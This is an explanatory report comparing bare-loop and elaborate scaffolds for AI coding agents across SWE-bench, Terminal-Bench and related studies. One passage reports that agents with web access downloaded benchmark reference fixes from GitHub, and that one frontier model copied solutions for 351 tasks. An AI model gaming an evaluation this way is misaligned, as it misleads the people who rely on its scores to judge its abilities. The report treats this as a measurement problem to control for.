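# Do elaborate agent scaffolds still help models trained for agentic work?

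## What does an agent scaffold do, and what is the least a model can run on?

An AI agent is a language model together with a program, called a scaffold, that lets the model work on a task over many steps. The model by itself only takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open a file, run a test or find out whether its last answer worked. The scaffold turns some of the model's text into actions on a computer, sends the results back as text, and eventually ends the run. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are programming agents. A user describes a bug, and the agent searches the code, edits it and runs the tests.

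In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues built a scaffold around purpose-made commands for viewing and editing files, and studied how the design of those commands changes an agent's behaviour. About a year later the same group released mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about a hundred lines of Python and whose only tool is a shell, the text interface for typing commands to an operating system. On its PyPI download page, the developers recommend mini-SWE-agent as the default choice and write that much of the earlier tool-building is "not needed at all" now that models are more capable.

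If they are right, much engineering effort is misdirected. The question also matters to people who test models for useful or dangerous abilities, since a low score may come from a weak model or from a poor scaffold around a strong one.

### The terms

Many sources call the scaffold a "harness". Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) treat the two words as near-synonyms in *Harness Engineering*, a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, though they note that "harness" tends to mean the finished product that a company ships. They also warn about a confusing third use, in which the SWE-bench "harness" is a program that gives tasks to a whole agent and grades the results.

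Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, describe an agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is everything else. They split H into six parts: what the model observes, what goes into its context (the text it reads before each reply), the control loop, the actions it can take, stored state, and checks on the work. They count a system as an agent only if it interacts with its environment in a loop and adjusts what it does as its observations change. A script that runs the same five commands whatever happens would not qualify, even if a language model wrote the commands.

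A bare loop is a scaffold in which the model issues a command, sees the output and repeats, using only a shell or a shell and a file editor. An elaborate scaffold adds other components to that loop. The scaffold gap, which can be negative, is a model's score in an elaborate scaffold minus its score in a bare loop on the same tasks.

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, a better scaffold, a larger budget of time and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or further training. Elicitation headroom is how much a model's score would rise with better elicitation. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks in a bare loop and 66 in an elaborate scaffold, and would solve 75 with the best possible prompt, scaffold and budget. The scaffold gap is 6 points, and the headroom is 15 points in the bare loop and 9 in the elaborate scaffold. In practice,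 nobody knows the best possible score. Evaluators can only try harder and see whether the score rises, so any headroom they measure is a lower bound, and a scaffold gap of zero does not prove that the headroom is zero.

Agentic reinforcement learning is training in which a model acts over many steps with tools and receives a reward when it solves the task. PSRL's *SWE Agentic RL*, a page of documentation for a training toolkit, gives a recipe for this that uses mini-SWE-agent. The model works on a software problem and submits a patch (a list of changed lines). A grader then starts a clean container (an isolated software environment), applies the patch, and runs both the tests that failed because of the bug and the tests that passed before and should still pass. The test outcome determines the reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely.

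A model that goes through this many times can learn both how to solve the task (task competence) and how to carry out a solution through a particular scaffold's tools and formats (interface competence). Mini-SWE-agent's developers clearly have interface competence in mind when they recommend their program to people who train models and "don't want to overfit to a specific agent scaffold".

### What a scaffold can supply

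Almost everything on this list is optional:

- Tools, and the format in which the model calls them. The format may be a structured record with named arguments or just a command inside ordinary text.
- A way to edit files. Barbaste and colleagues counted eight different strategies among their eleven agents.
- Context management. A model can read only so much text at once (its context window), so on a long job something has to go.
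- Planning prompts and imposed workflows, from a paragraph of advice to a fixed pipeline that first locates a bug, then repairs it, then validates the repair.
- Search over several attempts, where the scaffold runs the task more than once, or branches partway through, and picks a winner.
- Sub-agents: further copies of the model, each with its own history, that take on part of the work.
- Limits on steps, money or time.
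- Error messages, which decide how much the model learns from a command that failed.
- Stopping rules.

### mini-SWE-agent, one command at a time

In outline the whole of mini-SWE-agent is this:

```
history = [general instructions, task]
repeat:
    reply   = model(history)
    add reply to history
    command = the shell command in reply
    output  = run command in a new process
    add output to history
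until output starts with the submission marker, or a limit is reached
```

The project that maintains the SWE-bench benchmark calls this "a simple ReAct agent loop". ReAct is short for reasoning and acting. The model writes out its reasoning, takes an action, reads the resulting observation, and repeats. Barbaste and colleagues found some version of this pattern in all eleven of their agents, so the simple and complicated designs have the same basic structure.

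A small hypothetical bug shows what happens inside the loop. A web application splits search results into pages, and a user complains that the last result is sometimes missing. In `paging.py`, the expression `total // per_page` calculates the number of pages but rounds down. With 101 results and ten per page, it gives ten pages, so result 101 is never shown.

The run starts with a prompt, and Gulati's *Notes on mini-swe-agent* reproduces the one that version 1 of the program sent. The general instructions ask for a short passage of reasoning followed by exactly one command, or several joined into one line. The task message then gives the bug report, a recommended order of work (read the code, reproduce the problem, edit, check, try edge cases, submit), details of the operating system, and sample commands for creating, viewing and editing files. So even this bare loop includes a planning prompt.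 The default text in the code was shorter. A commenter quoted it in the online discussion of ghuntley's *How to build a coding agent*, and it contains only the task and two instructions, one on how to format a command and one on how to finish.

The model's first reply might contain the command `grep -rn "per_page" .`, which lists every line where that name occurs. Version 1 of the scaffold looks for the command in the text of the reply and checks that there is exactly one. Otherwise, it runs nothing, adds an error message to the history and continues the loop. Here there is one command, so the scaffold runs it and returns a code showing that it succeeded, along with the matching lines, one of which is in `paging.py`.

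Next the model prints that file. Then it reproduces the fault with a one-line Python command that asks for the number of pages for 101 results and prints 10. Then it edits the file:

`sed -i 's|total // per_page|(total + per_page - 1) // per_page|' paging.py`

The program `sed` replaces the first piece of text with the second and prints nothing. The model repeats its check, which now prints 11, and runs the project's tests. Finally, it issues a command that only prints a fixed marker phrase. The scaffold detects the phrase at the start of the output and ends the run.

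Each of those commands ran in its own process. A `cd src` would not have carried over to the next command, so the model has to put the `cd` in front of each command that needs it. mini-SWE-agent's *FAQ* explains why its developers chose this design. Earlier agents kept one shell session open, so the scaffold had to guess when a command had finished, and all the heuristics the developers tried were flaky. A bad command could also kill the session, and interrupting one could garble everything that came after. Separate processes avoid these problems, but the model cannot start an interactive program, such as a debugger, in one step and type into it in the next.

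The history only grows, so by the sixth command the model is rereading its five earlier commands and all their output. This is trivial for the paging bug, but on a job that takes hundreds of commands the history could fill the context window. Barbaste and colleagues confirm that the scaffold has no remedy for this and relies entirely on the size of the window. The benefit is that the record of the run is exactly the text the model saw, which the makers value for debugging and training.

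A run can also fail by reaching its limit on steps or cost. Barbaste and colleagues read version 2.4.5 and found a new limit on elapsed time and a new rule that ends the run after several malformed replies in a row. That version can also run a list of commands from one reply, though its prompt still specifies one command. The hundred lines are only the part that contains the loop. The whole package has around 5,000 lines, which puts it in Barbaste and colleagues' smallest size class.

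The FAQ lists the missing tools and the missing session as limitations but cites the program's SWE-bench scores as evidence that none of them is a problem in practice. SWE-bench jobs look a lot like the paging bug, so the scores don't settle whether these limitations matter on a job that runs all day.

### The same bug in an elaborate scaffold

Take the same bug to an elaborate scaffold and there is something extra at nearly every step.

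A scaffold may also give the model more information before its first command. Claude Code builds its prompt from a dozen or more named sections and looks for project notes that users leave for it in files. Aider, an open-source coding agent, builds a ranked map of the functions in the code, so the model could see `paging.py` before searching for anything. Claude Code also has 43 tools, too many to describe in full every time, so it loads a core set and lets the model search for the rest.

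Scaffolds also differ in how the model reads the file. The older SWE-agent has a file viewer that shows a hundred lines at a time and lets the model scroll. According to its documentation, its developers found that this worked best. Claude Code can run several searches and file reads at once if the model asks for them in one reply, which saves a few seconds on a bug this small.

The edit is where the scaffold could matter most. Suppose the model misremembers the line and writes `total//per_page`, without the spaces. In the bare loop, `sed` finds no match, changes nothing, prints nothing and reports success. The model discovers the failure only if it runs its check and sees that it still prints 10. Claude Code's editing tool requires a passage that occurs exactly once in the file and returns an error if it can't find one. Google's Gemini CLI tries looser and looser matches, and if they all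 fail, it calls a model a second time to repair the edit. SWE-agent adds a syntax checker that rejects any edit that would leave the code with invalid syntax. Scaffold designers also paid attention to commands that succeed without printing anything. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, explains in its account of SWE-agent that these empty replies are hard for a language model to interpret.

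All of this helps with interface competence. A model that reliably writes correct `sed` commands, and checks them, gains little from it.

While the tests run, other parts of the scaffold guard against problems. Codex runs commands inside a sandbox that restricts which files and network addresses they can touch. When a command would need a user's approval, Codex can have a second model session review it first. OpenHands, another open-source agent, looks for five patterns that suggest the model is stuck, such as repeating one action and getting the same result. Claude Code summarises the older part of the conversation when the history comes within about 13,000 tokens of the usable limit, and seven of the eleven agents do something similar. None of this should be triggered during the paging fix.

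In the bare loop, the model can end the run by submitting a change it has never tested. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, asks the model to continue instead of accepting its final answer if it has changed code without producing fresh evidence that the code works. Aider sends syntax errors and test failures back to the model up to three times.

A larger scaffold could also split the work. Claude Code can give research, implementation and verification to separate sub-agents, which is far more than a one-line fix needs.

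Much of the added code serves purposes other than raising benchmark scores. Barbaste and colleagues judge that most of the bulk in the production agents serves safety, user experience and extensibility, and that about three-fifths of one of them, OpenCode, consists of the apps and interfaces through which people use it. An elaborate scaffold may therefore be the better product even if it doesn't improve benchmark scores.

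### Other designs on the same scale

A slightly more elaborate scaffold than mini-SWE-agent gives the model a shell and a file editor, which is usually a single tool that replaces one exact passage with another. This still counts as a bare loop, and it avoids the silent `sed` failure.

Terminus, the test agent that comes with the benchmark Terminal-Bench, is about as sparse as mini-SWE-agent, but it gives the model one terminal that stays open. The model sends keystrokes and reads the screen, so it can operate a debugger or a text editor over many steps. The open terminal also makes it harder to tell when a command has finished, a difficulty that mini-SWE-agent was designed to avoid.

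Claude Code and Codex are among the more elaborate scaffolds. Each is also a native scaffold, meaning one that a model's developer ships for it, which makes comparisons hard to interpret. If a model does better in its native scaffold than in a bare loop, the scaffold may be better designed, or the developer may have trained the model in it.

Triframe doesn't fit neatly on this line because it adds deliberation where the commercial products add tools. It comes from METR, an organisation that measures the time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Before each action, calls to a language model acting as advisers suggest what to do next, the model drafts several candidate actions, and further calls acting as raters score them. Triframe then carries out the highest-scoring candidate.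 For the paging bug, it would go through all these steps just to decide whether to run `grep`. This is meant to catch bad steps before they do damage, which matters more when a task is long and mistakes are hard to undo. It also uses several model calls per action where the bare loop needs one, so a fair comparison has to account for the budget as well as the score.

### What the benchmarks ask of an agent

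SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problem reports from GitHub, which human reviewers selected from a larger set. The agent gets the code and the report and must change the code so that the project's tests pass. Its score is the share of problems it resolves. The SWE-bench team also keeps a "Bash Only" ranking, in which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, because scores on the main ranking depend on both the model and the scaffold.

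SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, has the same form but requires larger changes, often across several files, and uses some commercial code.

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and a task, such as building a program from source or setting up a server. Tests then check the machine's final state, regardless of how the agent reached it.

MLE-bench, from OpenAI, uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. The agent has to prepare the data, train a model and submit predictions. OpenAI's graders then compare the result with the human leaderboard and award medals accordingly. The tasks have no single right answer, and an agent with hours left can nearly always try another idea.

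## How much did scaffolds add for the models of 2024?

Published figures for how much scaffolds added to the scores of 2024 models range from about seven to twenty points, depending on what the researchers compared. Those models are several generations out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now, but they provide a baseline for judging whether scaffolds now add less.

### An interface built for a model

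The most careful early measurement comes from SWE-agent. Its designers started from the observation that people program better in a good editor than at a bare command line. A language model has different needs, since it can't skim, and every line it reads costs money and may distract it. So the designers wrote commands for a model to use, which they called an agent-computer interface. They read GPT-4 Turbo's attempts at a few tasks, changed whatever seemed to cause it problems, and then tried many combinations of the remaining settings.

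In the finished interface, a search lists its matches if there are 50 or fewer and otherwise prompts for a narrower query. The editing command replaces a range of lines and then displays the changed passage. Output older than the last five steps is reduced to a single line.

Yang and colleagues tested the interface on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 self-contained bug fixes. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 54 of them (18.0%) with the interface and 33 (11.0%) with only a shell. In their introduction, they give a larger gap of 10.7 points, but that compares SWE-agent, whose prompt included a worked example, with a shell-only agent whose prompt did not. The gap was 7 points when both prompts included the example and 9 when neither did.

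They also changed the interface one feature at a time:

| Version (GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-bench Lite) | Resolved |
|---|---|
| Full interface | 18.0% |
| No editing command | 10.3% |
| Editing command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No search command | 15.7% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines instead of 100 | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
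| All earlier output kept | 15.0% |
| No worked example | 16.3% |
| Shell only, with worked example | 11.0% |
| Shell only, without worked example | 7.3% |

The editing command mattered most. Without it, the agent did slightly worse than with the plain shell, even though it still had the search commands and the viewer. A badly chosen tool could also hurt performance. When search results came one at a time, as with "find next" in a text editor, the model stepped through every match until it ran out of money or context, and did worse than with no search command. The smallest drops in the table are five to nine tasks out of 300, which could be due to chance.

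The 7-point gap was measured only on GPT-4 Turbo, and the designers had tuned the interface to that model. Claude 3 Opus reached 13.0% with the same interface, but it had no shell-only run for comparison.

The scores are probably too high. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) reviewed the fixes by SWE-agent with GPT-4 that had passed the benchmark's tests. Some of the bug reports already contained the solution, and some of the fixes were wrong or incomplete. Discounting these cases cut the score from 18% to 9.33% on SWE-bench Lite and from 22.4% to 10.0% on SWE-bench Verified. These figures cover only SWE-agent, not the shell-only baseline, so we can't tell from them whether the gap between the two would also shrink.

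### Taking the decisions away from the model

SWE-agent gave the model better controls. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether it should have the controls at all. Their program puts a fixed series of questions to the model and never lets it choose what to do next:

1. The model sees the bug report and a list of the project's files, and picks the suspicious ones. A text-similarity search suggests more, and three files go forward.
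2. The model sees only the names of the classes and functions in those files, and picks the relevant ones.
3. It reads the code of those and names the places to change. The program asks this four times and keeps all four answers.
4. For each answer the model writes ten patches, which makes forty.
5. The model writes tests meant to reproduce the bug. The program runs them on the unrepaired code and keeps the most common one that does show the fault.
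6. The program runs the project's existing tests and the new test on the patches, discards the ones that do worse, and submits whichever patch occurs most often among the rest.

Agentless isn't an agent by Guo and colleagues' definition, since the model never acts on what it observes. With GPT-4o, it solved 96 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks (32.0%) at an average cost of $0.70 per task. SWE-agent with GPT-4o solved 55 at $2.53 per task. No open-source system in the comparison beat Agentless, though several commercial ones did. According to Xia and colleagues, OpenAI used Agentless to present the coding scores of GPT-4o and o1.

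A good part of the result came from choosing well among the forty patches. Agentless solved 77 tasks with a plain majority vote, 81 when it also used the existing tests, and 96 when it added tests that the model wrote. These tests helped even though most were faulty. Of the 213 that reproduced a bug, only 94 passed with the project's real fix applied.

The fixed pipeline struggled with bug reports that didn't indicate where the bug was. Commercial agents did better on those reports, and Xia and colleagues attribute this to the agents' freedom to search the code.

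### One model in several scaffolds

Xia and colleagues also list four systems that ran GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent scored 23.2%, AppMap Navie 26.2%, AutoCodeRover 38.4% and Agentless 38.8%, a spread of nearly 16 points with the same model name. They took the scores for the systems other than Agentless from the public ranking and each system's own reports, so the budgets differ.

The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model at the time, suggest an even larger effect. Xia and colleagues list it at 33.6% in SWE-agent, while *PatchPilot* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports 53.6% in its own scaffold. Both figures are for SWE-bench Verified, but they may be for different models. Anthropic used the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet for two models, and the second, from October 2024, was stronger. Xia and colleagues give the October date for another entry in their list but no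 date for the SWE-agent entry, so that figure may be for the older model. *PatchPilot* came out in February 2025 and could have used the newer one. Some of the 20-point difference may therefore come from a better model.

An experiment in the PatchPilot paper gives a cleaner figure. PatchPilot is a fixed pipeline like Agentless, except that when no patch passes its checks, it repairs the best one instead of starting over. Li and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Lite with the full pipeline and with a stripped-down version that located the fault, wrote patches and chose one by vote. The stripped-down version scored 32.7% and the full version 45.3%, a difference of 38 tasks.

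Not every part of the scaffold helped. Selecting patches only by whether they fixed the reported bug lowered the score from 38.7% to 37.0%, probably because it accepted patches that broke something else. Also using the project's own tests to select patches raised the score to 41.7%.

Li and colleagues also ran PatchPilot unchanged with different models. On 100 Lite tasks that at least one leading system had solved, it solved 19 with GPT-4o, 39 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 43 with OpenAI's o3-mini. So even in this period, when scaffolds made a large difference, changing the model could make a larger one.

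### Tasks that only some scaffolds solved

Average scores don't show whether different scaffolds solve the same tasks. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five open-source agents that all ran GPT-4o on the 300 Lite tasks. The best agent solved 147 tasks, but 184 were solved by at least one of the five and only 52 by all of them.

Hao and colleagues conclude that 37 tasks (184 minus 147) are "scaffold-fixable headroom", meaning that GPT-4o could solve them but the best scaffold prevented it from doing so. If they are right, a tester who ran only the best scaffold would have missed a fifth of the tasks GPT-4o could solve.

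Some of that fifth is due to chance, because a language model's replies vary from run to run. An agent that solves a task half the time will succeed at least once in five attempts about 97% of the time, and will succeed in all five about 3% of the time. Five runs of one scaffold would therefore also produce a large union of solved tasks and a small overlap.

The effect seems big enough to matter. SWE-agent's developers ran their agent six times on the Lite tasks and found that the average score hardly moved, while which tasks it solved changed considerably. Agentless provides a more direct comparison. It solves 96 tasks when only the submitted patch counts, and 126 when any of its forty patches for a task counts. Those 30 extra tasks come from one model in one scaffold, and are almost as many as the 37 that Hao and colleagues found by combining five scaffolds.

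Luck can't explain everything, though. The other four agents each solved between 102 and 119 tasks, at least 28 fewer than the best, and that gap is hard to attribute to chance if average scores are as stable as SWE-agent's were. To separate luck from differences between scaffolds, someone would have to run the best scaffold five times and compare all the tasks solved across those runs with all the tasks solved by five different scaffolds.

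The best agent's 147 is also surprisingly high, since the highest count Xia and colleagues list for a system running on GPT-4o alone is 114, from a commercial product. Hao and colleagues' five agents may be later or more expensive designs.

To score 184, a single system would also have to run all five agents and know which of their answers was right. Agentless had the same difficulty with its own patches. It generated a correct patch for 126 tasks, but its tests and voting selected a correct one for only 96 of them.

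### What the scaffolds made up for

Much of the trouble was that models used their interfaces poorly, especially when editing files. Even with the purpose-made editing command, SWE-agent had at least one failed edit in 51.7% of its runs with GPT-4 Turbo on the full benchmark. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2% after one failure. The syntax check helped because it kept the model from building on a broken edit.

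These models also handled long inputs badly. GPT-4 Turbo did worse when the viewer showed it a whole file. Xia and colleagues found that GPT-4o also did worse with full files. The code it selected included the right place to edit in 58.3% of tasks when it saw only file outlines and in 53.7% when it saw the full text, which also cost about seven times as much.

Poor judgement over many steps was another problem. Xia and colleagues point out that an agent might take 30 or 40 turns, so one misread result early on could spoil everything after it. Their pipeline gave the model few chances to go off course. It also didn't rely on the model to notice its own mistakes, because the program ran the tests and discarded the failures.

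A scaffold could help much less when the model lacked the skill to do the task. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort SWE-agent's failures into categories, after checking that its labels matched their own on 87% of a sample. Chains of failed edits accounted for 23.4% of the failures. In another 52.0%, the agent submitted a fix that was wrong or too narrow.

### Two tools and a better model

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had resolved 49% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, up from the previous best of 45%. Its scaffold was a bare loop with a prompt, a shell and a tool for viewing and editing files. The prompt suggested an order of work, but the scaffold did not enforce it. A run ended when the model stopped on its own or filled its 200,000-token context window.

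Anthropic built on SWE-agent's framework and put much of its effort into describing those two tools, testing the descriptions for ways a model might misread them. Models sometimes lost track of file locations after changing directory, so the editing tool accepted only full paths. The engineers tried several ways of specifying an edit and chose replacing an exact passage because it was the most reliable. SWE-agent's lesson about interfaces still applied, but two well-made tools were enough.

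Anthropic's engineers also found that the model corrected itself more often than older models and tried several solutions where those models had repeated the same mistake. Some of its runs took more than 100 turns, whereas Agentless was built because GPT-4o was unreliable over 40 turns.

The 49% doesn't prove that a simple scaffold beats an elaborate one, because Xia and colleagues don't list the models used by the systems that scored about 45%. Li and colleagues' figures allow a fairer comparison. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Agentless scored 50.8%, AutoCodeRover 51.8%, OpenHands 53.0% and their own PatchPilot 53.6%. If all four used the October model, the elaborate scaffolds added about 2 to 5 points over the scaffold with two tools. If any of them used the older model, its scaffold added more than its score suggests.

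OpenHands also may not count as an independent design. According to *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), version 2.1 of its agent kept Anthropic's prompt unchanged and added a system message (standing instructions that come before the task).

Li and colleagues saw a smaller example of the same change while building PatchPilot. Adding a written summary of each relevant function to the model's input helped GPT-4o but not Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o3-mini. Li and colleagues suggest that the stronger models could work out what a function did by reading it.

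## On coding benchmarks, how close do bare loops now come to elaborate scaffolds?

On coding benchmarks, a recent model's scores in a bare loop and in an elaborate scaffold usually differ by only a few points, and sometimes the bare loop scores higher. The best evidence comes from 2026 experiments that changed only the scaffold. Public rankings are weaker evidence because most pairs of entries differ in more than the scaffold.

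### Which pairs on a leaderboard are like for like

Every model on SWE-bench's Bash Only ranking runs in the same bare loop. The full ranking also includes systems that generate several patches for each task and have a reviewer pick one. The difference between a model's scores on the two rankings measures the scaffold's effect only if the model's version, settings and number of attempts are the same in both.

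Settings can matter as much as scaffolds. Many recent models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model writes to itself before it acts. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), the technical report on the model of that name, reports that raising the effort from 25 to 100 (the maximum) with the same scaffold increased the model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, from 66.0% to 74.2%.

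Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent read commands out of the model's text and, where the model allowed it, set the temperature (how random the model's word choices are) to zero. Version 2 uses the model's built-in tool-call format and leaves the temperature at its default. The maintainers of SWE-bench warn that scores from the two versions aren't necessarily comparable, so some of the rise in the bare loop's scores over time may come from the new version rather than from better models. They also say they don't tune the program for higher scores, whereas a company has a strong incentive to tune its own product.

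Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, list Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% in Claude Code, Kimi K3 at 97.5% in mini-SWE-agent and GPT-6 Astra at 96.9% in Codex. Dan and colleagues treat each row as one system made up of a model, a scaffold and an effort setting. Because both the model and the scaffold differ between these rows, the list doesn't show that Kimi K3 is a better programmer than GPT-6 Astra or that mini-SWE-agent is a better scaffold than Codex.

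Even in a well-matched comparison, a score gap between a bare loop and a scaffold can be due to chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite an experiment in which scores from ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points, and most published comparisons use a single run.

Copying is a problem too, since the real fixes for SWE-bench tasks are online. When Liu and Han allowed web access in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, and the researchers discarded those runs. Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the reference solution for 351 of the tasks it solved in the original SWE-Bench Pro. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of those tasks. Comparisons that allow network access therefore partly measure how readily each agent looks up the answer.

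### A new scaffold compared with a rerun

Liu and Han designed their experiment around these problems. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and blocked all network access except the connection to the model. They also did identical reruns of every model in at least one scaffold, and of five models in all three. The reruns show how much results vary when nothing changes, which can be compared with the effect of changing the scaffold.

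The comparison splits the usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified into the 45 hardest, which human annotators had expected to take a programmer more than an hour, and the remaining 447. All seven models attempted the hard set, and four also attempted the larger one. The table gives the scaffold gaps on the larger set in percentage points, with 90% intervals in brackets. Each interval is the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well.

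| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode minus mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to +1.1) | −4.7 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to +1.0) | −9.2 (−12.3 to −6.1) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 (0.0 to +3.2) | +1.8 (+0.4 to +3.2) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 (+0.4 to +3.9) | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.7) |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code scored 0.2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Of the three scaffolds, Claude Code sends the model the most text at every step and mini-SWE-agent sends the least. By comparison, Yang and colleagues found that SWE-agent's interface gave GPT-4 Turbo a 7-point gain over a plain shell.

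Claude Code had its best chance of showing an advantage with Claude Opus 5.5, since it is that model's native scaffold. On the 391 tasks that all three scaffolds completed, the model resolved 95.1% in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. The difference isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and its interval runs from about 0 to 4 points. On the 45-task hard set, Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three runs of Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

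The reruns show how easily a single run can suggest a false scaffold effect. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's first run on the larger set, its scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Across both runs, the gap shrank to 1.8 points, and no difference between scaffolds was significant after correction.

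Changing the scaffold also altered about as many individual results as rerunning the same setup. On the hard set, two runs of the same model in the same scaffold typically disagreed on 13% of the tasks, with one solving a task that the other failed. Two runs of the same model in different scaffolds also typically disagreed on 13%, and two runs of different models in the same scaffold typically disagreed on 26%.

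That bears on Hao and colleagues' 37 "scaffold-fixable" tasks, which GPT-4o solved in some scaffold but not in the best one. If each scaffold reliably solved its own set of tasks, a task that only one scaffold solved in the first run should be solved by the same scaffold in the second. Liu and Han checked this for the two Qwen models on the hard set, comparing scaffolds in pairs. In 12 cases, exactly one of the two scaffolds solved the task in each run. It was the same scaffold both times in 5 cases and a different one in 7. That split looks like chance, though 12 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect.

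The experiment did find some real scaffold effects, in both directions. OpenCode, an elaborate scaffold, had both the largest deficit and the largest lead over the bare loop. With Qwen3.8-27B it was about 9 points behind, probably because it doesn't ask the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. Replies hit the limit in 34 attempts, and 33 of those failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set, OpenCode solved 27 tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20.

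With 445 scored tasks and one run per scaffold, the experiment would miss many real gaps of less than about 5 points on a single model. A scaffold might be expected to help most on hard tasks, but the set of 45 hard tasks is far too small to settle small differences. On that set, averaged over all seven models, Claude Code scored 0.4 points above mini-SWE-agent, and OpenCode scored 1.1 points below mini-SWE-agent.

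### Larger changes, with scores near the ceiling

SWE-Bench Pro requires larger changes, so a scaffold has more to help with, but Dan and colleagues first had to repair the benchmark. Some tests checked for behaviour that the instructions never mentioned, and some grading programs rejected correct solutions. The team repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

They then ran three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi. Like OpenCode, Pi adds tools for reading, searching and editing files. Each model had one counted attempt per task in each scaffold, with a 50-minute limit.

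| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | OpenCode minus mini-SWE-agent (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | +0.8 (−1.0 to +2.6) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | +0.2 (−1.1 to +1.4) |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | +1.7 (−0.6 to +4.0) |

OpenCode was not significantly better than the bare loop for any of the three models. The bare loop even had a small handicap, because mini-SWE-agent stops any command after 30 seconds, so the models had to run slow tests in the background and wait.

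Inkling was the exception to the general agreement. It did worst in Pi, even though Pi has more tools than a plain shell, scoring 5.8 points lower there than in the bare loop and 7.5 points lower than in OpenCode. On 51 especially hard tasks within the benchmark, it solved 21 in Pi, 29 in mini-SWE-agent and 32 in OpenCode.

Dan and colleagues also calculated that the task explained 31.7% of the variation in outcomes, the model 2.65% and the scaffold 0.29%. Most of the rest can't be broken down further with a single attempt per task.

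Averaged over the three models, OpenCode solved 95.2% of the tasks and Pi 92.2%. This gap of 3 points between the best and worst scaffolds corresponds to the scaffold's 0.29% share of the variance. The model's 2.65% share corresponds to a gap of about 8.5 points between Kimi K3 and Inkling. The scaffold gap is therefore roughly a third of the model gap in points, but its share of the variance is much smaller because variance depends on the square of the differences.

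GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved more than 95% of the tasks in the bare loop, so even a perfect scaffold could have added only 4.4 points for one and 2.5 for the other. The close agreement shows that these models don't need an elaborate scaffold for these tasks, but not whether one would help on tasks they usually fail.

### Eight configurations of one DeepSeek model

DeepSeek-AI tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in five outside scaffolds and three modes of its own scaffold, DeepSeek Harness, keeping the sampling settings and tasks the same. No other source in this report tested a single model in as many scaffolds. The model attempted each DeepSWE task eight times and each Terminal-Bench 2.1 task three times, all at maximum effort.

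| Scaffold | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal mode | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard mode | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC mode | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% |

The two sparsest configurations came first and second on both benchmarks. On DeepSWE, mini-SWE-agent was 4.4 points ahead of Claude Code and 8.7 ahead of OpenCode.

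*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives no confidence intervals for this table. Each Terminal-Bench 2.1 score comes from 267 attempts across 89 tasks, and by a rough calculation, chance alone would move it by about 2 points either way. Mini-SWE-agent's 2.3-point lead over Claude Code could therefore easily be luck, though its 6.2-point lead over Codex is harder to explain by chance.

DeepSeek-AI takes the table as evidence that the model's abilities transfer well between scaffolds, which it credits to the variety of tools and formats in the training data. That seems fair in that the model worked in every scaffold. But its DeepSWE scores varied by nearly 9 points across scaffolds, which is more than most of the gaps that Liu and Han found and about as large as the gain from raising the reasoning effort from 25 to 100.

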